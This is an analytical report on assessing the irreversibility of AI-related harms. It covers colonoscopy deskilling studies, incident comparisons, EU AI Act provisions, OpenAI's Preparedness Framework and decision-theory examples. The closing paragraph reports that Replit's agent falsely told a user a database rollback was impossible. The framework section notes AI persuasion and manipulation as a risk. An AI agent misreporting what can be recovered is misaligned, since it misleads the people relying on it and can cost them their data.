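In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Some hospitals now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. If doctors come to rely on the marks, they may notice fewer adenomas when the AI is absent.

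The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and others in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes its design and results. The researchers reviewed past records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI into routine use. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

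The 19 doctors were all experienced. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Another review, *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, gives 22.1% for the later period, probably from an earlier report of the same study.

A fall of 6 points means that about 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients examined without AI learned that they had an adenoma. However, nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so the fall may have other causes. *Augmentation or erosion* lists longer-term trends, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients. For example, if doctors had tended to use AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas, even if the doctors were as skilled as ever. The researchers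 still found lower detection after adjusting for some differences between patients, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

During the study's later period, the centres were still using AI for other patients, so the disturbance had not ended. The study can therefore give the size of the perturbed state and an upper limit on *C* of about three months, but not *R*, because recovery can't be timed until the disturbance ends.

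A trial in Norway comes closer. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: without AI, with it, and without it again. They used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor found a *polyp* (any growth on the bowel lining) at least 5 millimetres across.

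| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its own starting level once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that using AI neither improved nor weakened the doctors' unaided skill.

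The trial has no recovery time either, because it found no loss to recover from, but it doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI was withdrawn were 0.93 times the odds before AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland. There is even less evidence on the inexperienced doctors, because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations after withdrawal.

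The Norwegian and Polish results could both be right. The Norwegian doctors used AI throughout the middle phase, so nobody measured what they could do without it then. They may have lost some skill and regained it within a few weeks of the AI being withdrawn. The final phase lasted months, so a short dip at its start would be hard to see in the average.

There is also some evidence that AI helps doctors who are still learning. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors who had trained with and without AI, and report better later results for those who had trained with it. They studied only six doctors. This result doesn't contradict the Polish one, because learning with AI is different from relying on it after a skill is long established.

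None of these studies measured a loss of skill and then tracked its return, so the recovery time, *R*, is unknown. An assessor can only work out the verdict for different values of *R*. The ratios below use a *C* of three months.

| Assumed *R* | *R*/*C* | *R*/*H* over a week | *R*/*H* over a year | *R*/*H* over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 | 4.3 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| 6 months | 2 | 26 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
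| 3 years | 12 | 156 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Never | No value | No value | No value | No value |

Each horizon fits the situation of a particular hospital or doctor. A week is how long a hospital might have to manage without its AI if the system failed. A year might suit a hospital that has decided to stop using AI and wants to know when its detection rates will be back to normal. Twenty years is the rest of a mid-career doctor's working life.

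If skill returns within a month, the loss is not irreversible by the AR5 test and is reversible over a year. If it takes three years, the loss is irreversible by the AR5 test and borderline over a year. Over a week, the loss is borderline or worse in every row. This is reasonable because a patient examined during the week of the failure gains nothing from the doctor's later recovery. Every finite loss in the table looks harmless over 20 years, but that horizon is much better suited to judging the effect on the doctor's career than the effect on patients.

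The natural way to find *R* is to withdraw the AI and test the same doctors repeatedly, but chance variation makes this slow. With 648 examinations, the margin of error on a rate like these is about 3.5 percentage points. Researchers would need about 7,700 examinations to show that detection was back within 1 point of 28.4%. Before the AI arrived, the Polish centres performed 795 in three months, and at that pace they would need more than two years. A study of many more hospitals could be faster, but a single hospital would need a long time to confirm recovery from its own figures, even if its doctors were back to normal within a month.

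This case is closer to the climate than the other two are on the question of whose efforts count toward recovery. After a hospital withdraws the AI, its doctors keep examining patients, and any skill that returns does so as a side effect of that ordinary work. An assessor can therefore use the IPCC's phrase "natural processes" almost unchanged, and add deliberate retraining as a second, perhaps faster, path.

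There is no sign so far of practical irreversibility. Practising without AI needs no new technology and hardly any money. But it leaves patients worse off wherever the AI was finding growths that the doctor would have missed, as it seems to have done for the inexperienced doctors in Norway. A hospital could limit this harm by doing some examinations without AI all along, though the Polish results suggest that this may not be enough, because those centres were doing examinations both with and without AI when detection fell.

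### Where the tests disagree

The two tests rank the three cases in opposite orders. The recovery times used here are 30 hours for the PocketOS outage, 14 days for the Hugging Face rebuild and, as an assumption for comparison, six months for the doctors' skill to return. The database ranks highest by *R*/*C*, at 12,000, followed by the rebuild at 3.1 and the doctors' skill at 2. The skill ranks highest by *R*/*H* over a year, at 0.5, followed by the rebuild at 0.04 and the database at 0.003.

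The reversal comes entirely from the choice of timescale. In these cases, slower damage also took longer to recover from. But from the database to the doctors' skill, *R* rises by a factor of only about 150 while *C* rises by a factor of nearly 900,000, so dividing *R* by *C* reverses the order.

Other disagreements arise within a single test. For Hugging Face's machines, the AR5 result depends on how the perturbed state is defined. *R* is 3 days if that state includes only the machines known to be compromised, and 14 days if it includes every machine the staff no longer trusted. For PocketOS, the result for practical irreversibility depends on whether help from Railway's chief executive counts. The doctors' case lacks an estimate of *R*, so agreeing on horizons or baselines would not settle it.

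In each case something also fell outside the main variable and did not recover with it, as the last row of the table records.

| | Database deletion (PocketOS) | Hugging Face intrusion | Doctors' skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and variable | Rental software: share of records that customers can use | Production machines: number that an intruder might control | 19 doctors in Poland: adenoma detection rate without AI |
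| Baseline | Records just before the deletion | None | 28.4%, in the three months before AI |
| Time to cause | 9 seconds | 4.5 days, or 2.6 for Hugging Face's own systems | 3 months at most |
| Recovery time | 30 hours | 3 days for known machines, at most 14 for the full rebuild | Unknown |
| Help counted | PocketOS and its host, Railway | Staff, outside specialists and AI tools | Ordinary work without AI |
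| Horizon | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| AR5 test | Irreversible (12,000) | From not irreversible to just irreversible (0.7 to 5.4) | Unknown: borderline (2) if *R* is 6 months, irreversible (12) if 3 years |
| AR6 test | Reversible (0.003) | Reversible (0.04 at most) | Unknown: reversible (0.5) if *R* is 6 months, borderline (3) if 3 years |
| Practically irreversible? | No with Railway's help, possibly without it | No | Unknown, but no sign of it |
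| What does not come back | Business that customers lost during the outage | Secrecy of what agents read or copied | Health of any patient whose missed adenoma becomes cancer |

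## Laws and company rules that depend on the verdict

Whether an AI incident counts as "irreversible" can determine whether a company must report it within two days or need not report it at all. Several laws and company rules use the word or a close equivalent, but few define it in much detail. An assessor usually has to infer from the wording whose recovery efforts count, how long recovery can take, and what the earlier state was.

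### High-risk systems in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on *high-risk* AI systems, many of which fall under a list of uses called Annex III. The European Commission can add a use to the list if its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as that of the uses already there. One of the eleven criteria for judging this, Article 7(2)(i), is how far the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical solutions available.

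Under this wording, assisted recovery counts, but only by means that already exist, so a developer can't rely on repairs that someone may invent later. The word "easily" limits how much effort recovery can take. The criterion sets no time limit and doesn't specify what state recovery has to reach.

Article 7's reversibility criterion ends with an exception that doesn't depend on recovery time. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible". Suppose an AI system rejects a woman's loan application because of her ethnic origin, and the bank corrects the decision the next morning. *R* is one day, so if *H* is one year, *R*/*H* is about 0.003. Under Article 7, the outcome still doesn't count as easily reversible, because it harmed her fundamental rights.

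The exception covers almost every harm the criterion is meant to assess. The Commission is assessing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and under the Act those harms never count as easily reversible. That seems to leave only outcomes that somebody corrects before they hurt anyone, such as a faulty ranking of job applicants that a manager notices in time. The exception is still useful because it stops developers from arguing that discrimination is a minor risk if a complaints office can undo it.

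In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no changes to this criterion or to the definition of a serious incident. The new law does ban AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. Lawmakers justify the ban partly by "potentially serious lasting psychological and other harms" in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They evidently cared how long the harm lasts, but the ban applies whether or not a victim recovers.

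### Irreversible disruption of infrastructure

One kind of serious incident under the Act is "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The Act doesn't define "irreversible". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists five signs to take into account:

- People have to rebuild physical infrastructure, or the incident destroyed specialised equipment that isn't readily available.
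- The incident contaminated water, soil or air.
- Nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct essential records, such as patient data.
- A critical point in a network, such as a power substation, is out of action and would take years to repair or replace.
- A satellite is lost, and replacing it would typically take years.

Deliberate repair clearly counts as recovery, and so does replacement, so restoring the same function is enough. The last two signs also give a rough recovery time. The draft describes the substation as permanently disabled although a new one may be running a few years later, which makes "permanent" relative. This is fairly close to the AR6 test, except that the draft gives nothing to compare those years with. The sign for contamination has no duration, so read literally, it could cover a spill that a river carries away in a day.

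The draft also does not specify which variable to measure. Suppose an AI system burns out a substation's main transformer. Engineers reroute the power within six hours, but a new transformer takes two years to arrive. *R* is six hours if the variable is the share of homes with electricity, and two years if it is the substation's capacity. The Act refers to the "operation" of infrastructure, which favours using the share of homes. The draft's own example favours using the substation's capacity, which has some merit because another failure during those two years could black out the town.

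Under Article 73, a provider, meaning the company that develops a high-risk system or has it developed, normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. A serious but reversible disruption doesn't meet the infrastructure part of the definition of a serious incident. The provider then has no duty under Article 73 unless the incident meets another part, for instance because it seriously harmed someone's health or property.

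Death is the clearest example of a categorical loss, yet it has the longer of the two deadlines, so the deadlines don't rank incidents by how irreversible they are. Lawmakers may have set a shorter deadline for a failing power grid because they thought authorities could still limit the damage.

Two days is often too short to estimate *R*. The European Commission wants an initial report even if it isn't yet clear whether the disruption is irreversible. PocketOS had its data back after 30 hours, and a hospital that recovered as quickly would know before the deadline that its disruption was reversible. If the hospital were still rebuilding patient records by hand on the second day, the provider should report, even if staff recovered everything three weeks later.

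Other parts of the draft come closer to a full definition. For damage to property, one factor is whether anyone can restore the property to "its former state", which serves as a baseline. For damage to the environment, the draft cites an EU directive on environmental crime that lists the baseline condition, how long the damage lasts and whether it is reversible. The directive treats duration and reversibility as separate factors, whereas the IPCC derives reversibility from duration.

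### The Code of Practice

Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The Act's definition of *systemic risk* covers a risk's scale and reach but doesn't mention reversibility. But the Code lists harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse among the characteristics of such risks.

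"Difficult" makes sense only if somebody is trying to reverse the harm, so the Code must include assisted recovery. The phrase covers harms that are difficult to reverse (practical irreversibility) and harms that are impossible to reverse (physical irreversibility). It specifies no recovery period or baseline, so two developers could disagree about whether a harm that takes ten years to repair belongs on the list.

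A developer can also follow the Code without making reversibility a condition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it meets the Code and a Californian law, defines systemic risk by severity. One example is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, however long the damage takes to repair.

### OpenAI's "irremediable" harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five criteria for deciding which AI capabilities the company tracks most closely. The risk from a capability must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with older tools) and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

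A risk meets the fifth criterion in OpenAI's framework if the severe harms follow immediately, or if they are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". The word "feasible" means that human efforts to repair the harm count, up to some limit that OpenAI doesn't specify. The framework sets no timescale for recovery. It uses baselines, such as the tools available in 2021, to measure what a model adds to people's abilities, not to define the state the world has to recover to.

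The two halves of the criterion resemble the two quantities in the AR5 test. "Instantaneous" describes how fast the harm arrives, much like a short *C*, and "irremediable" describes whether people can repair it. But OpenAI joins them with "or" instead of comparing them, so a sudden harm qualifies even if people could repair it within a year.

"Irremediable" also has an unusual meaning here. The other rules concern repair after the harm, but this one concerns whether people could still prevent the harm after the event that would cause it. Suppose an AI-designed poison gets into a reservoir and would kill thousands of people if they drank the water for a month. If the water company can shut off the supply on the first day, the harm isn't inevitable and so isn't irremediable, even though every death would be final. An assessor who put "irremediable" and "irreversible" in the same column of a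 table would confuse prevention with recovery.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets thresholds only for capabilities that meet five criteria, one of which is that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable. The tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI. Each has a "Critical" threshold, at which OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI gave self-improvement its own category partly because it considered a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities potentially irremediable.

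Persuasion is the disputed case. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* finds no technical reason for leaving persuasion out of the framework other than the fifth criterion. It accepts up to a point that a harm is less urgent to prepare for if people can deal with it once it starts. But people whom an AI system has persuaded may not want to undo the effect. As with the clerks whose records filled with errors, the harm weakens the people who would have to repair it. OpenAI covers harmful manipulation in its governance framework and suggests that monitoring after release may be the best way to address it, but monitoring works only if somebody notices the manipulation and still wants to stop it.

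The framework's wording may change soon. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives two causes: the breach and the finding that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that threshold, and still linked to the company's announcement of the 2025 version of the framework.

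### "Serious or irreversible" in climate law

Under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992), governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing measures where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". The convention adds that measures should be cost-effective. Classifying damage as irreversible doesn't require governments to take any particular measure.

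The convention's test is "serious or irreversible", while the AI Act's test for infrastructure is "serious and irreversible". A flood that ruins a city for five years would be serious enough for the convention even if the city fully recovered. A five-day power cut caused by AI could be just as serious for the people affected, but it would fail the Act's test because it ended. The outcome of a case under the Act can therefore depend entirely on the meaning of "irreversible", whereas under the convention the word matters only when the damage isn't serious.

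The table compares these rules with the AR6 test.

| Rule | Does deliberate repair count? | Timescale | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR6 test | No | Chosen by the user | The state before the disturbance |
| AI Act, Article 7(2)(i) | Yes, with available technical solutions | None | None |
| AI Act, serious incident, with the draft guidance | Yes | "Years", in two of five signs | Implied: the infrastructure works again |
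| Code of Practice | Yes, by implication | None | None |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes, if feasible | None | None for recovery |
| UN climate convention | Not stated | None | None |

All the AI rules count repair as recovery, so the IPCC's restriction to natural processes doesn't fit them. An assessor can use the rest of the AR6 test to fill the gaps in the rules by stating a time horizon and a baseline for recovery. A court or regulator could still reject the assessor's horizon or baseline.

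### Why irreversibility should affect a decision

Someone who can undo a mistake can reasonably act before knowing how things will turn out. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when a decision can't be undone and more information is coming, there is a benefit to not committing yet, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Economists call this benefit *option value*.

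Suppose a company can deploy an AI system now and gain 10 units. Continued use is equally likely to gain another 20 or lose 40, and the company will later learn which. It could instead wait until it knows, and deploy only if continued use would bring a gain. The expected value of waiting is 0.5 × 20 = 10.

If withdrawing the system undoes the harm completely, the company gains 10 now and then either 20 or nothing, so deploying is worth 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, and the company should deploy. If withdrawal undoes none of the harm, deploying is worth 10 + 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 40 = 0, and the company should wait.

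A company that didn't account for what it would learn later would value both deploying permanently and never deploying at 0, and have no reason to prefer either. It would overlook the option value of 10, which it loses if it deploys a system whose harm it can't undo.

Most harms are somewhere between these extremes. Let *f* be the fraction of the later period that recovery takes, and suppose the harm builds up evenly until then. The bad outcome then costs 40*f*, so deploying is worth

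10 + 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 40*f* = 20 − 20*f*

This equals the value of waiting when *f* is 0.5. If the later period is also the horizon and recovery takes no longer than that period, *f* is *R*/*H*. The values in the table are for a period of 10 years.

| Recovery time | *R*/*H* | Value of deploying now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0 | 20 | 10 | Deploy |
| 2.5 years | 0.25 | 15 | 10 | Deploy |
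| 5 years | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 7.5 years | 0.75 | 5 | 10 | Wait |
| 10 years | 1 | 0 | 10 | Wait |

None of these harms is irreversible by the AR6 test, because *R* is never longer than *H*. The company should still wait in the last two cases, so a yes-or-no label leaves out information that the decision depends on.

No single recovery time is the right limit for every decision, because the point at which deploying stops being the better choice also depends on the stakes. If *g* is the immediate gain, *p* the probability of the bad outcome and *c* its full cost, deploying is better when *f* is less than *g*/(*pc*). Raising *c* from 40 to 400 lowers this limit from 0.5 to 0.05, which a recovery of only six months is enough to reach.

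The example assumes that the company learns the same things whether it deploys or waits. If it can learn only by deploying, waiting is worth nothing, and deploying is better for any *f* below 1. AI developers are partly right when they say, as they often do, that they need real use to discover a system's faults, but a small trial may be enough. If a trial at a tenth of the scale brings a tenth of the immediate gain, risks a tenth of the harm and shows whether the system is harmful, it is worth 1 + 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 4*f*, or 11 − 2*f*. Even if the harm never fades (*f* = 1), the trial is worth 9, compared with 0 for full deployment. A trial doesn't help if a small release can do all the damage, as when a company gives a model's weights to a few people and one of them publishes the weights.

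The company may also keep the gain of 10 while other people bear the loss of 40, in which case it will want to deploy whatever the value of *f*. That is a good reason to have a law, though it doesn't show that the law should use the word "irreversible".

### Why rules still need a label

Laws need thresholds because a provider either has to send a report within two days or doesn't. Calculating the better choice in the example requires *g*, *p*, *c* and *f*, and hardly anyone will know all four on the second day of a power failure. A label also lets companies prepare. If they know that losing patient records with no backup counts as irreversible, they can decide in advance who will call the regulator.

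A threshold also treats companies alike. If each company did its own calculation, one with an optimistic estimate of *R* would face lighter duties than a careful one. With a threshold, companies would still be tempted to estimate *R* optimistically, but only in cases near the line.

These arguments favour a precise threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, criticises OpenAI's safeguard requirements for similar vagueness, because nobody can tell what level of assurance would be enough. A rule for infrastructure could define a disruption as irreversible if "the operator cannot restore the earlier level of service within 30 days by its usual means". This definition includes a baseline, a time horizon and a limit on effort. The 30 days would be partly arbitrary, like a speed limit, but people could openly debate the number and change it.

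A regulator could keep both the label and the estimate by using the threshold to decide who must report and requiring each report to give *R* and the assumptions behind it. Authorities deciding later whether to suspend the system would then have the information that the label leaves out. Duseja's Systemic Irreversibility Baseline would need the same reporting requirement, because it also sorts harms with a threshold.

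### What a wrong label costs

In the example with a cost of 40, either mistake loses the company 10 on average. If it labels a fully reversible harm irreversible, it waits and gets 10 instead of 20. If it labels an irreversible harm reversible, it deploys and gets 0 instead of 10.

With a cost of 400, a false alarm still loses 10, but a missed case loses 190 because deploying is now worth −180. One missed case therefore loses as much as 19 false alarms, and the company should wait if there is more than a 5% chance that the harm is irreversible. This is the best argument for the climate convention's rule, because 5% is far below full scientific certainty. The argument works only when the possible harm is very large compared with the gain, so it doesn't justify treating every AI system as a potential catastrophe.

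Wrongly labelling a harm "reversible" also means that nobody sets aside money for repair, and that the authorities may never receive a report under the AI Act. The European Commission describes these reports as an early warning system, so a provider that wrongly expects a quick recovery may leave other operators without a warning about the same fault.

Wrongly labelling a harm "irreversible" keeps useful systems from patients or customers who would benefit from them. It may also send regulators more reports than they can read. Similarly, the European Commission says it limits reports of rights violations to large-scale cases so that authorities don't collect reports that need no action.

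Calling a loss irreversible can also stop people from trying to repair it. A company that has lost its customers' records has an interest in using the label, because nobody will ask it to pay for a restoration they think is impossible. Lemkin got his database back because he tried a rollback that Replit's agent had said was impossible. A regulator should therefore ask for evidence of failed recovery attempts before it accepts that a loss is irreversible, as it would ask for a tested backup to support a claim of reversibility.
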